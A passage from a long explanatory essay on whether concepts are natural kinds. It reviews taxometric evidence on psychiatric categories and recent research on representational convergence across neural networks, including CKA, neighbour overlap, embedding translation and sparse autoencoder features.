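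If the types differ by an average of 2 points on each of those two symptoms, and a fraction p of the people at a given level are ill, the covariance at that level is p(1 − p) × 2 × 2. That is 0.04 when 1% are ill, 0.36 when 10% are, and 1 when half are. The covariance therefore rises to a peak and falls again as the fraction who are ill grows, while on a continuum it should stay fairly flat.

*Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* describes two other methods. MAMBAC splits people into two groups at every possible cutoff on one symptom and looks for a cutoff that best separates the groups' averages on another symptom. L-Mode combines all the symptoms into one score and checks whether its distribution has two peaks.

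Early researchers judged these graphs by eye. Since 2007, most have compared them with graphs from two sets of simulated data, one built from types and one from a continuum. They summarise the result with the Comparison Curve Fit Index, or CCFI:

CCFI = distance from the continuum graph / (distance from the continuum graph + distance from the types graph)

If the real graph is 0.06 from the continuum graph and 0.02 from the types graph, the index is 0.75. Values above 0.55 favour types, values below 0.45 favour a continuum, and the rest are ambiguous.

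*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) was the first meta-analysis of this research, covering 317 results from 183 articles. About 76% of the results favoured a continuum, 17% favoured types and 8% were ambiguous. The estimated average CCFI was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), and none of the 17 areas of research clearly favoured types. The average was 0.42 for mental disorders and 0.36 for normal variation, such as personality, a difference that could be due to chance.

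Different research groups found types for seven variables, and most results for each variable agreed. One was biological sex, which shows that the method can find types. The others were alcohol dependence, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia, but most of these findings had been replicated only once. Haslam and colleagues speculate that some such types may come from learning that pushes people towards an extreme, not from a distinct biological cause.

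The results depended heavily on the choice of analysis. Meehl first used these methods to look for a type of person vulnerable to schizophrenia. Of 33 results on related personality traits that didn't use the CCFI, 29 favoured types, compared with only one of the 11 that did use it. These were different studies, but the contrast holds across the whole field, where 58% of results obtained without the CCFI favoured types, compared with 17% of those obtained with it.

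The choice of people can matter just as much. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a single trait that followed a bell curve, with three symptoms that reflected it imperfectly. The top 1% of people received a diagnosis. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of them, so researchers often recruit patients separately. The simulation did the same by adding 1,000 people with the diagnosis. In 1,000 repetitions, the CCFI never fell below 0.80, although there were no types. The added patients made extreme cases far too common in the sample, much as the collector on the south island kept the extremes and left out most of the birds in between.

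With an ordinary sample of 2,000 people, without the extra patients, the median CCFI was 0.47, and the middle 95% of values ran from 0.40 to 0.58. The index rarely indicated types, but it was often ambiguous. It did worse than in earlier simulations, where an average across several methods gave the right answer 99.4% of the time.

Toffalini and colleagues also reviewed 85 analyses of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment. Types appeared in 20 of the 31 analyses that had probably mixed samples in this way, but in only 8 of the other 54. All four studies that treated autism as a type distinct from the general population involved some mixing, which weakens the case that autism is a type. All five studies that examined ADHD as a disorder found a continuum. Representative surveys avoid the mixing problem, and *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative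 surveys* reports a continuum among German adolescents.

A disorder on a continuum can still be real and severe, and doctors still have to decide whom to treat. But two observers could agree on the scale and draw the line in different places, as they could with a smoothly varying hormone in the northern birds, so the diagnosis itself is a poor candidate for a natural abstraction.

Symptoms alone may also fail to reveal a type that has a distinct cause. Many patients in nineteenth-century asylums had general paresis, which caused grandiose delusions, slurred speech and eventually paralysis. In 1913, Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the bacterium that causes syphilis in the brains of patients who had died of general paresis, and doctors later learned that penicillin could halt the disease. Penicillin does not help patients who have similar delusions but no syphilis.

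## Measured agreement between trained networks

Mayr and the Arfak hunters had the same kind of eyes, as do any two doctors who agree about a diagnosis. Neural networks let us compare learners that have less in common, such as one trained only on photographs and another trained only on text. If both place the same things close together, similar senses can't be the reason, although people took the photographs and wrote the text.

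### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that networks trained on different data and tasks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Huh and colleagues compare photographs and sentences to those shadows, and think that more capable networks recover more of the reality that produces them.

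"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that networks should converge partly because the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks should also come closer to the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. This resembles Wentworth's argument for convergence and has the same weakness, which is that even if few representations work well, there may be more than one.

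Their main experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They ran the images through vision networks and the captions through language models. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest images in the vision network and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then counted how many of the ten images matched one of the ten captions. The neighbour overlap, here with k = 10, is the average share that matched. They computed it for every pair of layers, one from each network, and kept the highest score.

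Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks. But the scores reached only 0.16, meaning about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 of the ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could do more of 19 visual tasks agreed more with one another.

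The trend depended on some choices of method. A language model produces a separate list of numbers for each word or part of a word in a caption. Averaging those lists gave the published trend, while using only the last list gave no strong sign of agreement. Huh and colleagues first used a different similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which showed only a very weak trend. They consider CKA too strict because it takes into account exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That objection is reasonable, but the CKA result still shows that the trend depends on the choice of similarity score.

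### Learning what occurs together

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument about an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, and each event produces one picture and one description. No two events look the same or have the same description. A "contrastive" learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together or came from random moments. For the best possible learner, the dot product of the two representations equals, up to a constant,

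log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two observations occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated. Its average is the mutual information. Suppose robins appear in 1% of scenes, worms in 2%, and both together in 0.2%. They occur together ten times as often as they would if unrelated, so their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 10, or about 3.3. The value depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same whether the learner sees pictures of robins and worms or reads the words.

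The argument fails if an observation loses information. Suppose sparrows appear in 3% of scenes and are unrelated to worms, and that robins and sparrows never share a scene. A blurry camera that can't distinguish the two birds records "small bird" in 4% of scenes, and a small bird with a worm in 0.26%. The value is now about 1.7, so the learner that uses the camera no longer agrees with the one that reads words. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only observations that lose no information. In a small test, they found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision networks.

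*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a table of such values isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection seems mostly about wording, since a full table of dot products determines the representations up to a rotation or reflection. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise more serious problems. The table may differ between collections of data. It would also cover billions of items, and representations of only a few thousand numbers each can reproduce such a table only if it has a special form. It is also unclear why the argument should apply to language models, which mostly learn by predicting the next word. So the argument describes one way agreement can arise, but nobody has shown that it produced the agreement in the experiment.

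### Two similarity scores that can disagree

Neighbour overlap considers only which items are closest. CKA uses every pair of items. To calculate it, one subtracts the average representation from each item's representation, then makes a table for each network with the dot product of every pair of items. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treating each as one long list:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

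Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of items i and j in one network, and Lᵢⱼ is their dot product in the other. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Suppose two networks represent six things by a single number each:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Trout | Salmon | Oak | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 1. But network A has the fish between the birds and the trees, while network B has the trees in the middle. When each item has only one number, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two rows, which is about 0.25 here.

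CKA can also be high when neighbour overlap is low. Suppose network C has a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a duck at 3, a trout at 20, a salmon at 21 and an eel at 23. Network D is the same, but with the sparrow and duck swapped and the salmon and eel swapped. Every animal has a different nearest neighbour in D than in C, so the neighbour overlap is 0. CKA is still about 0.97, because both networks keep the birds far from the fish.

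### How much agreement chance produces

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher agreement scores without agreeing more. One reason is width, the number of values in each representation.

Suppose two networks each assign random numbers to every input. Long lists of random numbers are almost at right angles, so in each network's table the dot product of an item with itself is large and all the others are comparatively small. This alone makes the two tables look alike. With n inputs and d random numbers for each, CKA is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 when d is 1,024 and 0.8 when d is 4,096. Real representations are less random, so the effect on them is usually smaller, but Gröger and colleagues prove that width can also inflate CKA when two networks do share something.

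Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If the networks are unrelated, the expected overlap for k neighbours and n items is k/(n − 1), however wide the networks are. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01.

More layers also inflate scores, because researchers compare every pair of layers and keep the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. If chance scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 independent scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. More capable language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so width and depth could by themselves make scores rise with capability.

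To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, then recalculate the scores for all the layers and keep the highest, as before. Repeating this many times shows what scores the same two networks get when there is no relation between images and captions. The threshold is roughly the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

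or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment with 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but neighbour overlap's correlation stayed near 0.85. Other scores that depend on the whole arrangement of items behaved like CKA, and those based on neighbours behaved like neighbour overlap. They found the same contrast when they compared language models with networks trained on video.

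A correlation of 0.45 is still some relationship, although Gröger and colleagues found no systematic rise in the corrected CKA scores. The 204 pairs are also far from independent, because the language models came from only three families.

When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that emphasises small distances, they found no agreement after the correction. The networks seem to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships". This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but networks can also have the same neighbours at different distances, as A and B do.

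Bangachev and colleagues doubt the explanation based on width. They point out that trained representations are far from random, and they found that these don't get closer to right angles as networks get wider. They suggest that wider networks have more room to keep different attributes apart, which would make their representations genuinely more similar. That may be right, but it affects the explanation more than the correction, because shuffling uses the networks' actual representations and its baseline doesn't depend on treating them as random numbers.

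### Links and distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole collection and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap covers only close items and ignores how close they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that either difference could explain Gröger and colleagues' result, and try to separate their effects.

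They use a minimum spanning tree to cover the whole collection without comparing one network's distances with another's. They build each tree by linking the two closest items, then the next closest pair, and so on until everything is connected, skipping any pair that earlier links already connect. Single linkage, the clustering method described earlier, joins groups in the same order. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

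After correcting for chance by shuffling, You and colleagues found that both neighbour overlap and tree overlap generally rose with capability. They then took distances into account by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling each network's distances to a common standard. τ controls how strict the comparison is. As they made it stricter, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened, for close neighbours and for the tree alike. They conclude that networks converge on which items are linked, at both scales, and much less on distances.

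Some of this weakening follows from how strict the test is. If one network's link is 10% longer than the other's, it keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1, but less than a ten-thousandth when τ is 0.01. You et al. also used a τ of 0.0001, at which a difference of a tenth of a percent removes nearly all the weight. Two networks could be very similar and still fail that test, and scores close to zero leave little room for a trend.

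Tree overlap also depends heavily on local structure, because the link from each item to its nearest neighbour is always in the tree, and these links make up at least half of it. Networks A and B share three of their five links (robin to sparrow, trout to salmon, and oak to birch) but differ in the two that connect the groups. Tree overlap could therefore rise with capability just because the networks agree more about nearest neighbours. Counting only the links between larger groups would give better evidence of agreement about the whole arrangement.

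### A larger gallery

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 items as queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, or "galleries". For the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in a gallery of 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

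We would expect such a fall if the networks agreed only on broad categories. Suppose two networks sort everything into the same 100 categories but order the items within each category independently. If the gallery has ten items in each category, a query's ten nearest neighbours in both networks are the ten items in its category, so the overlap is 1. With 10,000 items in each category, the expected overlap between the two sets of ten neighbours drops to 0.001, although neither network has changed. But if k grows with the gallery and stays at 1% of its items, the overlap remains 1.

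Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agreement stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was always 1% of the gallery (150,000 neighbours in the largest one). The original test also used about 1%, with ten neighbours out of 1,024. In the large galleries, a vision network may place a photograph of a car next to other cars in the same pose, while a language model places its caption next to captions about the same model of car. Many of the few remaining matches were near-duplicates that Koepke and colleagues had failed to remove.

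An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance in a gallery of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance isn't enough to show convergence. That is fair, but even a slight difference between two networks will change the ten nearest neighbours if the gallery is dense enough, so the size of the drop in overlap means little without a comparison. In their own tests, pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large galleries.

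Two vision networks have an advantage in this comparison, though, because both receive details that a short caption leaves out. To test whether the missing details explained the gap, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, written by a Gemini model for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into labelled classes. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words. By then, agreement had reached 83–92% of the level between vision networks when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% on a score that ranks all pairs of images from most to least alike in each network and compares the two rankings.

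CKA was higher because a few broad directions of variation dominate it. When Koepke and colleagues used only the three strongest directions, the ranking score was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. The weaker directions contained more than noise, since adding them kept bringing each network closer to its own full ranking. The researchers conclude that vision and language share broad categories but organise the details differently, and they compare this to animals with overlapping Umwelten, or perceptual worlds.

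Relative to the agreement between vision networks, vision and language networks agreed about as well within ImageNet classes as between them. When only images from the same class were ranked, agreement between vision and language was 77–85% of the level between vision networks. When only the class averages were compared, the score was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. The lowest figures came from ranking all the individual images together, where most pairs come from different classes. The large galleries are good evidence that the very nearest neighbours differ, but the ImageNet results suggest that the networks still share a good deal of structure within a category.

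Koepke and colleagues also checked whether agreement has kept rising as language models improve, using 55 models and the original 1,024 items. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend from Huh and colleagues' models predicted recent models' agreement worse than guessing those models' average. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. Koepke and colleagues kept the vision network fixed, which might limit agreement, but agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2. In a gallery of a million items, the trend disappeared at k = 10 and came back when k was 1% of the gallery.

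They use these findings to reinterpret Gröger and colleagues' result. Since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test, they argue that the "local" agreement that survived the correction and the "global" agreement that vanished both reflect the same broad overlap. They are right that Gröger and colleagues' experiment doesn't test agreement about the closest items in a dense collection. The Aristotelian hypothesis still fits the evidence if "local" means the nearest 1%, but fits much less well if it means the nearest ten among millions.

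The two kinds of agreement seem to be different. If they were the same, the correction should have affected both trends similarly, but it roughly halved one correlation with capability and left the other almost unchanged. CKA depends on how far apart the broad groups are as well as on which items belong to them, as networks A and B show. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that global agreement increases as language models become more capable, but it did not disappear after the correction. The corrected CKA scores on ImageNet were close to those between vision networks.

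### Agreement through shared attributes

Neighbour overlap shows that two networks place the same items together, but not why. Bangachev and colleagues argue that the networks share a list of attributes for each object, and that each representation is roughly the sum of a few attribute directions, with different weights. The idea that networks represent attributes as directions that add up is one form of the Linear Representation Hypothesis.

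This could explain why networks agree about neighbours but not about distances. Suppose a robin and a sparrow share the attributes "small", "bird" and "able to fly", while a robin and a minnow share only "small". If the attribute directions are at right angles, the dot product of two animals is the sum of the squared weights of the attributes they share. A network that gives every attribute a weight of 1 has dot products of 3 for the robin and sparrow and 1 for the robin and minnow. If another network gives "small" a weight of 1.5 instead, the dot products are 4.25 and 2.25. The sparrow is nearer to the robin in both networks, but the distances differ.

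Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this, but it guarantees agreement only when one pair of objects shares sufficiently more attributes than another. When the two pairs share similar numbers of attributes, which pair is nearer can depend on the weights. This fits the result with large galleries, where the closest candidates probably all share most of their attributes with the query.

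To test the idea, they trained sparse autoencoders for 30 sets of representations from text, image and mixed models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, in this case 16,384. The neighbour overlap was usually higher for the rewritten representations than for the originals, especially between a vision network and a language model. Rewriting also closed most of the gap for one family of vision networks that had agreed unusually poorly with the others.

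This is closer to what the natural abstraction hypothesis needs, because a shared attribute is more like a shared concept than a shared neighbour is. But the method assumes part of the answer. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that methods of this kind assume the shared representations are sparse, meaning that only a few attributes apply to each object. Bangachev and colleagues also chose how many entries could be active at once and discarded entries that were active for more than 10% of the items. Two networks could also share more neighbours after the rewriting even if their dictionaries didn't match entry for entry.

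They compared the dictionaries more directly by finding the best one-to-one matching between the entries of two models. The entries matched better than they did after shuffling the items, by thousands of standard deviations. This shows that the dictionaries are related, but not that most entries have a close counterpart, because with enough data even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from chance.

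Another of their experiments suggests that some disagreement comes from a lack of data. They compared language models with models built to represent text, using common English words, and found more agreement about the more frequent words. The pattern held for nouns, verbs and adjectives separately. The shortfall for rarer words grew roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, the same way the error in an average grows as the sample shrinks. If a lack of data explains this pattern, more training would remove some of the differences between networks, but not those that come from what pictures and captions leave out.

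### Which differences count

Whether two networks have the same representation depends on which transforms we treat as changing only how a representation is described. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* describes the Platonic hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that we can't judge the hypothesis true or false until we specify the transforms.

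Rotating a representation or stretching it equally in every direction leaves neighbour overlap and CKA unchanged, but stretching it in a single direction can change both. For the four birds in the rectangle, changing the units of mass changes each bird's nearest neighbour. If one network recorded mass in tens of grams and another in units of five grams, their neighbour overlap at k = 1 would be 0 and their CKA about 0.80, even though both had recorded the same facts.

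Trained networks with identical outputs can also differ by an invertible linear map. One could use a score that no such map changes, but it can be useless with few inputs. Simon Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that every pair of networks gets a perfect score if each representation has at least as many numbers as there are inputs and no input's representation is a linear combination of the others. Two networks that represent each of 1,024 captions with 4,096 numbers would usually get a perfect score for this reason. A stricter score would allow only changes that preserve every distance exactly. Yao and colleagues think that models with different widths and training tasks generally can't agree in that sense.

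So the Platonic hypothesis is nearly trivial under one choice of allowed transformations and almost certainly false under another. Existing experiments mostly allow rotations and even stretching, but researchers based that choice on their similarity scores, not on the hypothesis. Agreement also depends on the inputs, because two networks that agree about Wikipedia images may disagree about medical scans.

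Naming the transforms would make the hypothesis testable, but it wouldn't determine what the networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog or horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. Two networks that both confused horses with dogs could have identical representations and a perfect similarity score, but the score wouldn't show which description is right. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a representation, and how that use contributes to the network's successes and failures.

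## Experiments that vary training and analysis

We can't tell from a similarity score alone why two networks agree. Two vision networks may place robins near sparrows because of what birds are like, because the networks share a design, or because they learned from the same photographs. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one condition, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the same concepts return. They couldn't do this with a human taxonomist, because they can't raise the same person again with different eyes. Networks suit this kind of experiment. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that experimenters know a network's architecture, data, task and learning rule exactly, and can record every weight as the network learns.

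### Which dimensions recur in vision networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision networks on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs, on a scale where 1 means identical representations and 0 means very distant ones. They then looked for 50 "dimensions" that reproduce this table:

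similarity of i and j ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ

Here wᵢₖ is photograph i's nonnegative score on dimension k. If a robin scores 0.9 on an animal dimension and 0.3 on a red one, and a tomato scores 0 and 0.8, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Mahner and colleagues gave every network the same photographs, which let them compare dimensions by their scores on those photographs. They matched each network's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other network, and corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A dimension's "universality" is its average agreement with its counterparts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

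The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network typically agreed only to about 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64% of the highest possible score. The scores don't seem to depend much on the particular photographs, because the networks ranked similarly on a collection of cluttered scenes (a correlation of 0.81). Untrained networks scored close to 0.

People then looked at the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a type of object or a theme, such as animals or food. But universal dimensions contributed no more to a network's own similarity table than the others. Much of each network's organisation is therefore specific to that network and hard for people to describe.

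To find out what produces universal dimensions, Mahner and colleagues compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect:

| What varied | What stayed roughly fixed | Networks | Effect on average universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Images and task | 64 | Not significant |
| Task | Architecture and images | 23 | Group averages from 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Learning with or without captions | Type of architecture and images | 9 | Not significant |
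| Size of the image collection | Type of architecture | 12 | Not significant |
| Choice of web images | Architecture and task | 7 | Less spread than in random sets of seven |

They conclude that no single choice accounts for universality. I think this understates the effect of the task. The type of task explained about 60% of the variation among the 23 networks. Networks that learned to recognise objects and scenes scored highest, though all the group averages were far below the full set's median of 0.22. The range of training images also seems to matter. In a separate comparison of four networks, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

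Some of the comparisons were also too small to rule much out. Whether a network was trained with captions explained an estimated 38% of the variation among nine networks, which is a large effect even though it wasn't statistically significant.

So a network seems to need varied images and a task that rewards telling objects apart before it develops many of the shared dimensions. We would expect this if concepts depend partly on an observer's purposes, as they did for the hawk and the parasite. Further training to match human similarity judgements also raised universality in eight of nine networks. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours networks built for tasks people find useful, and that the photographs show everyday objects. The experiment therefore can't show whether networks built for purposes unlike ours would share these dimensions.

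### Networks that predict the results of actions

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict the same environment makes such networks more alike. Each world model had a vision network that stayed fixed during training and a six-layer predictor that learned. They varied the vision network between models and kept the predictor's design and the five simulated environments the same.

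The four types of vision network differed in training and architecture. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with captions, and MAE by filling in missing patches of images. These three are transformers, and the fourth, ResNet, is an older convolutional design.

The predictors might agree only because their vision networks already did. To check this, Li and colleagues measured neighbour overlap among the vision networks, then among the predictors after one and ten passes through the training data. Overlap was usually lower among the predictors after one pass than among the vision networks, but it had often risen again by the tenth. Meanwhile, the predictors mostly didn't become more like their own vision networks. The later agreement therefore seems to come from learning to predict, at least for the transformers. But it didn't keep rising steadily when training continued to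 about 50 passes.

The predictors that used ResNet stayed far from the rest. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture. Poor performance isn't an obvious alternative explanation, because in a maze task the ResNet version reached its goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than the versions with the three larger DINOv2 networks. But ResNet also differs from the others in size and training, so the experiment doesn't establish that architecture is the cause.

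Li and colleagues tested whether one network can use another's representation, which neighbour overlap doesn't show. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and trained only small adapters to connect them. With DINOv2 layers first and SigLIP layers last, the combined network succeeded in 90% of maze trials, compared with 100% for either network alone. In a harder task with a wall, it succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 90% and 86% for the original networks. With MAE layers first, success fell to 2% or less in the wall task but stayed above 70% in the maze.

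Li and colleagues summarise each result by dividing the combined network's success rate by the product of the two original rates. This makes the results look better than they are, because the product of two rates below 1 is smaller than either rate. By their measure, the 62% success rate becomes a "retention" of 0.80, but it is only 72% of the weaker network's rate. The adapters may also account for some of the success, since they are trained too.

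*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect agreement in some cases. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns from pairs of related observations by predicting the representation of one from the other. In an idealised setting, JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation if their pairs relate the same states of the world and the best solution is unique up to rotation. When the pairs relate different states, the size of the mismatch limits how far the representations can differ.

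The theorem's guarantee depends on how observations are paired. If one network is trained on pairs that link each bird to its nest, and another on pairs that link each bird to its predators, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will represent birds alike, even if both see every bird. Researchers could test whether the pairing matters by changing the pairs while keeping the observations the same.

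### Translating without paired examples

The adapters in the joined networks learned from matching inputs. A harder test is to translate between two networks without matching examples. Suppose we have a million embeddings from each of two text models. The two sets come from different passages, and we don't know which passage produced which embedding. We want to convert the first model's embedding of a passage into the one the second model would have produced.

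Translation is possible only if the two models arrange passages in similar ways and the arrangement isn't too symmetrical. Suppose one model places three birds at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places the same birds at 13, 12 and 10. We can match the birds without their names, because the distances 1, 2 and 3 each appear once in each model. If the second model had arranged the birds differently, the best match could be wrong. We also couldn't tell one end from the other if both models had spaced the birds evenly.

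Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator called vec2vec, which passes embeddings from both models through a common space. Training rewards it for three main things:

- another network can't distinguish its translations from the second model's real embeddings;
- translating an embedding there and back returns the original;
- the dot products between passages stay the same.

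*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* places vec2vec in a line of work that began with matching word embeddings from different languages.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of new passages and checked how often the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings was the right one. For pairs of models with different base networks, it was right 82–100% of the time. Six of the 20 translations were between models built on the same base network, BERT. These six are weak evidence, because the nearest embedding was right at least 99% of the time even without translation.

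The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, and they did much worse on medical records. They found the right record only 1–60% of the time when translating between models with different base networks. Translation from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, to a text model called Granite was right 72% of the time, but translation between CLIP and another text model, GTE, was almost never right.

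The choice of similarity score makes a large difference here. When Jha and colleagues translated from the model GTR to GTE, the average cosine similarity between the translation and the right answer was 0.87 for ordinary passages and 0.84 for medical records, but the share of correct matches fell from 93% to 12%. This may be because medical records resemble one another, so a translation can be close to the right record and even closer to several wrong ones.

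Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the method with a simpler one that works more reliably. The new method groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters with k-means, then matches clusters across models using the similarities among each model's clusters. It repeats this 30 times because a single run is often wrong. It then uses the matches to find a rotation that maps one model's embeddings onto the other's, and refines that rotation.

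This method found the right match 96–100% of the time for every pair of text models, using about 26,000 embeddings from each model instead of a million. One pair needed 30 clusters, and some of its runs still fell to about 90%. Dar tested the method only on passages from the same source it had learned from, so these results don't show whether it would do better on medical records.

I think Dar's result is better evidence of shared structure than the original, because a large network might distort one arrangement to fit another, whereas a rotation preserves all distances. (Dar's final map is an average of rotations, so it can change distances slightly.) The result also suggests that k-means finds corresponding clusters in different models, even from different sentences. Still, the average cosine similarity between translations and right answers was only 0.49 to 0.71. Dar notes that this understates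 the agreement, since the method first removes the average embedding. The limited similarity does fit the earlier finding that networks are more alike in which items they place close together than in the exact distances.

In both experiments, the two sets of passages came from the same source and so covered the same mix of topics. If a tenth of the passages are about sport, each model should have a sports cluster of about the same size, which could help a translator match the two clusters. A stricter test would give one model mostly news and the other mostly recipes. All the models had also learned from text that people wrote, so we can't tell from successful translation whether their shared arrangement comes from the world or from how people write about it.

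### Changing the tool of analysis

The experiments so far changed the network, but researchers can also keep the network fixed and change the method that extracts concepts from it. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Bangachev and colleagues used to compare attributes, rebuilds each representation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers usually call these entries "features" and hope that each one is a concept the network uses, such as "percentage sign" or "adverb of frequency".

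Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model, the text and its order the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They matched the entries of two autoencoders' dictionaries one-to-one. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the two entries and between the directions that rebuild the representation.

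Only 42% of entries were shared between dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for the small language model Pythia 160M, and only 30% between dictionaries of 131,000 entries for the larger Llama 3 8B. The test was fairly generous, since a cosine of 0.7 allows the directions to be about 46 degrees apart. Many of the entries that didn't recur had clear meanings, so an entry that people can easily interpret may still be missing from another dictionary.

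A direction can fail to recur even when both dictionaries capture the same thing, so this result is not necessarily strong evidence that the entries are artifacts of the tool. Suppose a network represents something in a plane. One dictionary might have three directions in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might have three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can rebuild every point in the plane, but every direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them counts as shared.

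In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders, differing only in their seeds, on one layer of the language model GPT-2. About 52% of the 16,384 entries had a close match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% had one in at most 5%. The unstable entries did not recur individually, but together they covered similar lower-dimensional regions across dictionaries.

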